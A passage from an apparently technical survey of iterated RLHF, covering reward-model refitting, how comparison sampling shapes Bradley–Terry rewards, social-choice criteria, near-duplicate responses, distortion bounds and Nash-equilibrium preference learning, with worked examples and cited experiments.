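If every response has its own free score, the inner product equals 1 and the correction is exactly the misfit. When both responses come from the same policy, the first-order condition makes the misfits average to zero for every response, so the correction would not change the loop in the running example, and A would still replace B. Gauthier and colleagues draw the second response from a fixed reference policy, so in their setting the average need not be zero once the policy has moved. The failure they aim to prevent arises mainly when the reward model is too simple for the true reward.

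In their simulation with a neural network, the policy chooses a point in ten dimensions, and the true reward has a sharp peak at one target. The reward model has two hidden layers of 32 units each and learns from the true rewards of sampled points instead of pairwise comparisons. Over 4,000 rounds, standard training first approached the target and then drifted away, while the corrected version converged to it. With 256 units per layer, standard training mostly avoided this failure.

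The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. The loss in this simulation was not, since the smallest eigenvalue of its Hessian was negative at all 81 points checked. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the version with the inverse Hessian, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

The language model test started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short responses to one prompt, and the method selected the one with the highest score and trained the policy to make it more likely. The reward model was then updated on a pair made up of the selected response and one from a frozen copy of the initial model. Instead of raters, the same frozen copy scored each response based on the probability it assigned to the text, and the label was σ of the difference between the two scores. The labels therefore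 followed the Bradley–Terry model, so rater disagreement did not affect the results.

A separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions. Win rates exclude ties.

| Comparison | Wins, losses, ties | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correction using the frozen model's preferences vs standard | 440, 256, 121 | 63.2% |
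| Correction estimated from successive reward models vs standard | 242, 201, 374 | 54.6% |

In the first row, part of the gain may come from extra information, because the correction uses the true label for each of the eight candidates when selecting one, while standard training uses only the reward model's scores. In the second row, the method estimates the misfit from how much the reward model's latest update changed its predictions, so it needs no additional labels. Its advantage is small, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029 and only one training run per method. Neither correction clearly changed scores on two tests of general knowledge.

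### Evidence that fresh labels help

Experiments on iterated training mostly find that refitting the reward model works better than keeping it fixed. Long training against a fixed reward model often lowers the true reward, as in the length example. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the standard way to study this overoptimisation. A large "gold" reward model replaces the raters, and a smaller reward model is trained on its choices. Researchers can then measure the true reward of any policy directly.

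*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a gold model over several rounds. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round as the reward models became more accurate, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds without eliminating overoptimisation. The most robust design restarted the policy from the base model in each round, although this left less room for optimisation.

Restarting from the base model has a similar effect to keeping the reference fixed, since both prevent small changes from accumulating over rounds. In the running example, a fixed reference keeps B slightly ahead at β = 1, while a reference that follows the policy leads to A. The simulation and the theory of Chen and colleagues both support anchoring, though for different reasons.

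The gold-model results are consistent with the reversal in the running example. A gold model, like the stand-in rater in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, causes no rater misfit, so fresh pairs help by reducing estimation error and class misfit. The running example has neither of these errors, and its reversal comes entirely from disagreement among raters. A real system may have all three errors, so a new round can make the reward more accurate on current responses and also change how it combines the raters' preferences.

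Collecting human labels in every round is expensive. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) refit the reward model without them. They first train the policy with direct preference optimisation, using the current reward model to choose between the policy's responses. For each prompt, they then generate one response from the new policy and one from the old policy, and train the reward model as if raters had preferred the new policy's response. To limit errors, they discard pairs in which the old reward model strongly favours the old policy's response.

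Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 23.1% to 54.1%. Three rounds of direct preference optimisation with on-policy pairs reached 47.2%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions, the method reached 38.4% and direct preference optimisation reached 34.7%. The refitted reward model performed about as well as GPT-4o on RewardBench.

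The source of the improvement is unclear, because in an idealised version the refit adds no information. In that version, the chosen response is drawn from the new policy and the rejected one independently from the old policy. Pukdee and colleagues show that the score fitted to such data is log(π_new/π_old) up to a constant. An exact update makes that logarithm β times the old reward, so the refit returns the old reward multiplied by β. In the running example with β = 1, B would lead A by 0.36 in every round and the policy would converge to B, whereas fresh human labels lead to A.

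Real training differs from this idealisation because the policy generalises from the prompts it was trained on, the filter removes some pairs, and the researchers keep the best of several saved policies. Any of these might improve the reward model, but none of them measures how the raters would compare the new responses.

### Keeping old comparisons or replacing them

After collecting new labels, a developer can refit the reward on the latest round alone, which estimates the KL projection for the current policy, or pool all rounds, which estimates the projection for the average of their comparison distributions.

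In the running example, pooling delays the reversal but does not prevent it. Suppose the developer draws the same number of pairs in every round and fits the reward to all pairs collected so far. B's lead over A is then 0.36, 0.19, 0.08, 0.01 and −0.03 in the first five rounds, so A takes the lead in round 5 instead of round 3. The early rounds contain many comparisons with C, which favour B, but later rounds add almost only comparisons of A with B.

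The pooled reward also keeps B about one point above C, the abandoned response, because the pool retains the early comparisons between them. The reward fitted only to the latest round loses most of that difference. If the policy began to produce C again, for instance because of a new prompt, the pooled reward would still penalise the flaw.

Training the reward model on only recent samples may not be enough. In Gauthier and colleagues' simulation with the small reward model, standard training approached the target when the reward model was trained on every sample collected so far. Keeping only the latest 50 or 500 samples was not reliably better than keeping just one. The simulation had no rater disagreement, so the full history helped only by covering regions that the policy had left.

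Pooling comparisons from all rounds has two drawbacks when the model is misspecified. Most of the comparisons may come from earlier policies that are no longer in use, and the fitted reward may not rank responses by win rate, as with any reward fitted to pairs from several sources. Importance weighting, as in Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, can correct both problems.

### Stable policies and optimal policies

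Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* in 2020 for settings in which deploying a model changes the data it is later judged on. Two ideas from that field describe where iterative RLHF can end. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data it produces.

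Repeated refitting and retraining can converge only to a stable policy, meaning one that another round leaves unchanged. In the running example with a fixed uniform reference and β = 1, the mix of 41% A, 43% B and 16% C is stable. When the reference follows the policy, any policy that always produces the same response is stable, because it generates no informative comparisons. Of these, only the policy that always produces A is robust to small changes. For example, if a policy that always produces B starts to produce A occasionally, A's share grows in every round.

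A policy can be stable even if raters don't like it. With the same raters, a uniform π_0 and a reference that follows the policy, the loop settles on B if 40% of draws are off-policy and on A if 30% are. Each end point is stable under its own data collection.

Gauthier and colleagues' leader anticipates the refit and seeks a performatively optimal policy. For Bradley–Terry rewards, the comparisons don't fully define this goal because they don't determine the overall level of the scores. For example, if C's score is set to 0 in every fit, the uniform policy has an average learned reward of 0.65, and a policy that almost always produces A has 0.20, ignoring the KL penalty. If A's score is set to 0 instead, the averages are −0.15 and 0, so the A policy looks better.

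The reward's level, which comparisons leave undetermined, doesn't affect the ordinary policy update because it cancels within a round. But a policy trained to raise its average reward across refits can gain from a shift in the level alone. The theory avoids this ambiguity by assuming a strongly convex loss, which in practice requires a regulariser, such as a penalty on large parameters, to set the level. The choice of regulariser then partly determines which policy counts as optimal.

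## Which comparisons should define the reward

In the running example, B leads under uniform sampling because of its wins over C, a flawed copy of B, and A leads when C is rare. The two rankings give different weight to the same raters' disagreements, and neither is an estimation error. A is ranked first by 55% of raters and last by 45%, while only 5.5% rank B last.

The preference matrix does not show which response raters value more on average, because it records how many prefer A to B but not how strongly. Suppose 55% of raters value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 45% value A at 0 and B at 1. B then averages 0.945 and A only 0.55. If the 55% instead value A at 1 and B at 0.1, and the 45% value A at 0.9 and B at 1, A averages 0.955 and B 0.505. If every rater picks the response they value more, both populations choose A over B 55% of the time.

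Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, offers several standards for a good ranking. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, list three that concern majorities:

- Majority consistency requires that a response ranked top by more than half the raters comes first.
- Pairwise majority consistency requires the ranking to follow the pairwise majorities whenever these form an order.
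- Condorcet consistency requires that the Condorcet winner comes first.

With uniform sampling, the Bradley–Terry reward violates all three standards in the running example because it ranks B above A. Xiao and colleagues cite Noothigattu and colleagues (2020), among others, for the general finding that reward modelling fails such tests. One argument for B is that all three standards ignore the size of a majority, so A's 55% over C counts as much as B's 90%.

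### A fixed, broad distribution

Some developers may want to use one broad distribution of comparisons throughout training. The reward then means the same thing in every round and continues to penalise flaws that the policy has stopped producing. Developers who decide what to estimate before active collection also need to choose a fixed distribution.

The main objection is that no fixed distribution respects majorities for all possible raters. Chen and colleagues prove this for IPO with a uniform reference. The result also holds for Bradley–Terry fits with free scores and independent draws, because they rank responses in the same order as IPO.

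A variation on the running example shows why. Let a share 1/2 + δ of raters prefer A to each other response, while 90% still prefer B to C. A has the higher win rate only if

δ > 0.4 μ_C.

If C makes up 2% of the draws, A needs more than 50.8% of the raters to get ahead of B. B stays ahead if A's majority is small enough, however rare C is.

The best response can rank far below second. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any number K of responses above two, there is a transitive preference matrix under which the best response can take any rank from first to K − 1, depending on μ. For example, suppose that response 1 of ten beats each of the others 51% of the time, and that each of responses 2 to 10 beats every later one 99% of the time. If nearly every draw from μ is response 10, responses 2 to 9 win 99% of their comparisons and response 1 wins 51%, so response 1 ranks ninth. If nearly every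 draw is response 5, only responses 2, 3 and 4 rank above response 1, so it ranks fourth.

The best response can't come strictly last, because its win rate is at least 1/2 and the average win rate, weighted by μ, is exactly 1/2. For some transitive matrices, no μ that produces every response gives the full majority order, but strongly transitive preferences keep that order under every μ.

### Near-duplicate responses

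A uniform distribution also depends on which responses are on the list, so adding duplicates can change the reward even when the raters stay the same. Adding a duplicate of C to the running example raises C's share of the pool from one third to one half, and B's lead over A grows from 0.36 to 0.69. Adding duplicates of A and B has the opposite effect, and A leads once the pool contains more than seven versions of A and B for a single C.

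*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* requires that adding a response very similar to an existing one change the learned reward very little. The paper proves that the usual regularised fit fails this requirement and proposes a weighted fit. This fit places the responses in a space where similar texts lie close together, such as an embedding space. Each response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. The fit multiplies the loss on each pair by the product of the two responses' weights, so it ranks responses by a win rate in which each opponent counts in proportion to its weight instead of equally.

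To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three kinds of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art did after they added near-duplicates. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards in both datasets. The researchers caution that the test does not show how common near-duplicates are in real data. Their theory assumes many comparisons for every pair, but each response in the test had only one, as in most real datasets. They suggest grouping similar responses first, so that each group has more comparisons.

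The weights are less stable for responses that are close together in the space but not equally good. In the paper's illustration on a unit square, a response in one corner has a weight of 0.375. When a near-duplicate is added beside it, the corner response's weight falls to 0.025 and the near-duplicate gets 0.395. This is harmless if raters treat the two alike, but in the running example C resembles B and raters choose B 90% of the time.

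Suppose the space is a line from 0 to 1, with A at 0, B at 0.9 and C at 1. A's weight is 0.45, B's is 0.50 and C's is 0.05, so A ranks first. If B and C swap places, C's weight becomes 0.50 and B ranks first. The paper's guarantee assumes that every rater's reward changes smoothly with distance. When raters react sharply to a small flaw, the guarantee applies only to responses much closer together than B and C.

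### Several similar responses in one query

Similar responses can distort the reward in another way when raters choose from more than two at once. The usual extension of Bradley–Terry assumes that raters choose response y from a set with probability e^(r(y)) / Σ e^(r(y′)), where the sum is over all responses in the set. The ratio of two responses' probabilities then does not depend on the other responses in the set, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

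In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when raters violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). They sampled answers to "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" from GPT-3.5, which tended to be brief, and from GPT-4, which gave more information. GPT-4 also played the annotators. The researchers asked it to pick its favorite answer as someone who wanted a concise one with probability 0.3, and as someone who wanted to learn more with probability 0.7. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, however many answers each query contained.

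They then trained reward models based on a small PaLM 2 model, using 800 queries for each format, and tested them on pairs with one answer from each source.

| Answers in each training query | Test accuracy | Source that usually gets the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| One from GPT-3.5, one from GPT-4 | about 70% | GPT-4 |
| One from GPT-3.5, three from GPT-4 | below 50% | GPT-3.5 |

The reversal follows from the model's assumption. In the four-answer queries, three similar informative answers split 70% of the choices, about 23% each, and the brief answer gets 30%. The fit therefore gives the brief answer a reward log(0.30/0.233) = 0.25 higher than each informative answer's. In the two-answer queries, the informative answer's reward is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher than the brief answer's.

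Xu and colleagues suggest that converting such choices into pairs might be more robust, but warn that it could have other flaws. It would not help here if the chosen answer counted as beating each of the other three. In 100 queries, the 30 choices of the brief answer would produce 90 wins over informative ones, and the 70 choices of an informative answer would produce only 70 wins over the brief one, so the brief answer would again lead by 0.25. Having raters compare one brief and one informative answer at a time avoids the problem.

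The paper shows results for one prompt, with simulated annotators and three random seeds, and reports that other prompts gave similar results. Its theory also covers a population split into two groups, each indifferent among the responses of its preferred type. If the policy writes the majority's type 80% of the time and each query shows four responses, the reward favours that type only when more than 66% of people prefer it. With two responses, the threshold is 50%. Sampling the majority's type more often thus makes the fitted reward less likely to favour it.

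### Average utility and the current policy

Another standard for the comparison distribution is how satisfied users are with the resulting policy. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between x and y by a personal Bradley–Terry model, preferring x with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))). The constant κ measures how decisively users choose. (The paper calls it β, which here already denotes the strength of optimisation.)

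The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. This ratio is calculated for the worst-case population, assuming unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means the method's policy always achieves the highest possible average utility among allowed policies.

Some loss is unavoidable. When each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

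D = (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

when there are many responses. If users choose a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 in 99% of comparisons, κ is 4.6 and D is 2.34.

For example, suppose 2.3% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0, while the remaining users give the special response 0 and all others 0.01. Every pair then splits evenly, because the first group chooses the special response almost every time and the rest only slightly prefer the other response. The special response has an average utility of 0.023 and each of the others 0.0098, but no one can tell from the comparisons which response is special.

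| Method | Distortion with no limit on the policy | Distortion when the policy must stay near a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward, responses drawn independently | at most D², and at least about κ when κ is large | grows at least exponentially with κ |
| Bradley–Terry reward, correlated pairs | no upper bound proved | can be arbitrarily large |
| Nash learning, described below | D | D |

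In the first column, the D² guarantee holds for every sampling policy μ that can produce all responses. At κ = 4.6, the guarantee is 5.5, so the learned policy achieves at least 18% of the best average utility. By this worst-case standard, the choice of μ matters little if the learned policy is unconstrained.

The choice of comparisons matters much more when a KL limit keeps the policy near its reference. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses, here called X, Y and Z. Suppose 4% of users value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0, while 96% value Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0. X's average utility is 0.21 and Y's is only 0.04. With κ = 4.6, X beats Y 70% of the time, but Y beats Z slightly more often than X does (4.9% against 4.6%).

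If Z makes up 99% of the compared responses, the fitted reward ranks Y above X, just as C affects the order of A and B. When the reference policy almost never produces Z, the trained policy chooses between X and Y. It picks Y and gets about a fifth of the utility it could have had. At κ = 10, a smaller minority can make the loss approach a factor of 640.

This result supports comparing responses that the policy can actually produce, because the failure occurs only when a response that the policy almost never writes dominates the comparisons. It doesn't prove that on-policy sampling is safe, since Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when μ equals the reference policy. The bounds are for constructed worst cases and do not estimate the loss in any deployed system.

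Another objection to on-policy sampling is that how the reward resolves disagreement between raters then depends on the stage of training. In the running example, the reward switched from B to A between rounds.

The same concern applies to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between answers from two anonymous language models, ranks the models with a single Bradley–Terry fit. The site compares new and highly ranked models more often than others, which concerns Gölz and colleagues because their worst-case bound no longer holds when pairs are correlated.

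### Adapting the sampling or the labels to the majority

No fixed distribution μ over the compared responses puts the Condorcet winner first for every preference matrix that has one, but Chen and colleagues prove that for each such matrix, some μ does. The simplest such μ draws the winner almost every time. The winner is then compared mostly with itself, so its win rate is close to 1/2, while every other response is compared mostly with the winner and loses more often than not.

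In the running example, any μ with C below 1/8 is enough. Chen and colleagues note that the distributions in their proof give more weight to preferred responses, as a well-trained language model tends to do. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every outsider by majority. Even if the majorities form a cycle, a suitable μ ranks every member of this set above every response outside it.

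But the developer needs to know the majorities to choose μ. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the preference matrix from the comparisons, for instance with algorithms that choose the next pair based on earlier results, but leave the design of such a procedure to future work. Even with a good estimate, a developer who chooses μ so that A wins has already decided that A should win. Someone who thinks B is the better compromise has no reason to accept that μ.

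Changing the labels can achieve the same thing without adjusting μ. Xiao and colleagues suggest having several raters judge each pair and recording only the majority's choice. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by how many others they beat (the Copeland rule), so a Condorcet winner comes first.

Labelling each pair by majority vote also protects the order from the choice of μ. When the majorities contain no cycle, the table of majority choices is strongly transitive, so by Chen and colleagues' theorem the fit recovers the majority order under every μ. The fit still needs a limit on the scores, as with any labels of 0 and 1. This method can require many labels per pair. When 55% prefer A to B, about 270 raters must judge the pair for the vote to favour A 95% of the time. The vote also discards the size of each majority, which is the information that favours B.

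Xiao and colleagues also use this argument to explain why RLHF works well in practice. In most datasets, at most one person labels each pair, so the recorded preference is already 0 or 1, and a response that wins all its comparisons in the dataset gets the highest score. But a different response may win among the raters as a whole.

If one random rater labels each pair in the running example, A wins both its comparisons 30% of the time and B wins both of its 40% of the time. So B is the dataset's winner more often than A, even though A is the population's winner. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts will also average their labels, which again produces probabilities between 0 and 1. The theorem is correct for a single table of labels, but it is weak evidence that RLHF follows the majority.

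### Replacing the score with pairwise probabilities

The remaining option is to replace the per-response scores with a two-input preference model like that of Munos and colleagues, whose ideal predictions do not depend on the sampling policy. With one score per response, the predictions for different pairs are linked, so an error on one pair can reduce the loss on another. A sufficiently flexible two-input model can predict each pair separately, and the loss on a pair is smallest when its prediction equals P_ij. How often raters compare the pair changes the weight of its loss but not the prediction that minimizes it.

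A real preference model can still depend on the sampling for three reasons:

- It may have few labels on some pairs. If the policy produces A, B and C 49%, 49% and 2% of the time, 10,000 comparisons of different responses estimate the A–B probability with a standard error of 0.005 and the A–C probability with one of 0.026.
- It may have no labels on other pairs, and must then predict them from similar ones. If the policy never produces C, the prediction for A over C will probably resemble the one for A over B.
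- It may be too simple. In the length example, suppose the predicted log-odds are linear in both lengths and reverse when the two responses swap places. They must then equal a constant times the difference in length, which is the same linear reward that changed sign with the choice of pairs.

To turn the probabilities into a policy, Munos and colleagues look for the one that does best against its strongest opponent,

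π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a rater prefers a response from π to one from π′. At this Nash equilibrium, no other policy wins more than half of its comparisons with π*.

They illustrate the benefit with three groups of raters whose combined preferences form a cycle. When the groups are almost equal in size, a policy that maximises the Bradley–Terry reward always produces one response, and a tiny change in group sizes switches it to another. The equilibrium instead mixes all three responses in nearly equal proportions, which change smoothly with the group sizes.

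*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can find this equilibrium by playing against itself. In each round, the method samples several responses from the current policy, compares them in pairs, and rewards each one by the share of the others it beats. This reward estimates the response's win rate against the current policy, so the method in effect uses on-policy sampling without fitting a Bradley–Terry model.

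The average of the policies over all rounds provably approaches the equilibrium, but the policy in each round may oscillate. Swamy and colleagues tested their method on simulated control tasks where the preferences came from several sub-populations and formed cycles. Their method reached the equilibrium mixture, while a reward-model method always converged to a single behaviour.

The equilibrium also has a better guarantee on average utility. It wins at least half of its comparisons with every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues use this fact, and a linear function of the two utilities that bounds the logistic curve from above, to show that the distortion is at most D. The bound holds for every reference policy and KL limit, and for every comparison distribution that includes all pairs. At κ = 4.6, it guarantees at least 43% of the highest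 achievable average utility.

These arguments are strongest when preferences form a cycle. If a Condorcet winner exists, the equilibrium without a KL limit always produces it. In the running example that is A, which 45% of raters rank last. The equilibrium therefore leaves a significant part of the population consistently unhappy, which Swamy and colleagues say it never does. The policy can also change abruptly, switching from always producing A to always producing B if A's support against B slips from 50.1% to 49.9%.

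The Nash objective thus favours the majority, as does a μ with a small share of C. This preference is easier to revise with a two-input model, because a developer can use the same estimated probabilities to compute the equilibrium, the win rates under uniform sampling or the win rates against any other μ. The developer can then compare the resulting policies without new labels, provided that raters have compared the relevant pairs.
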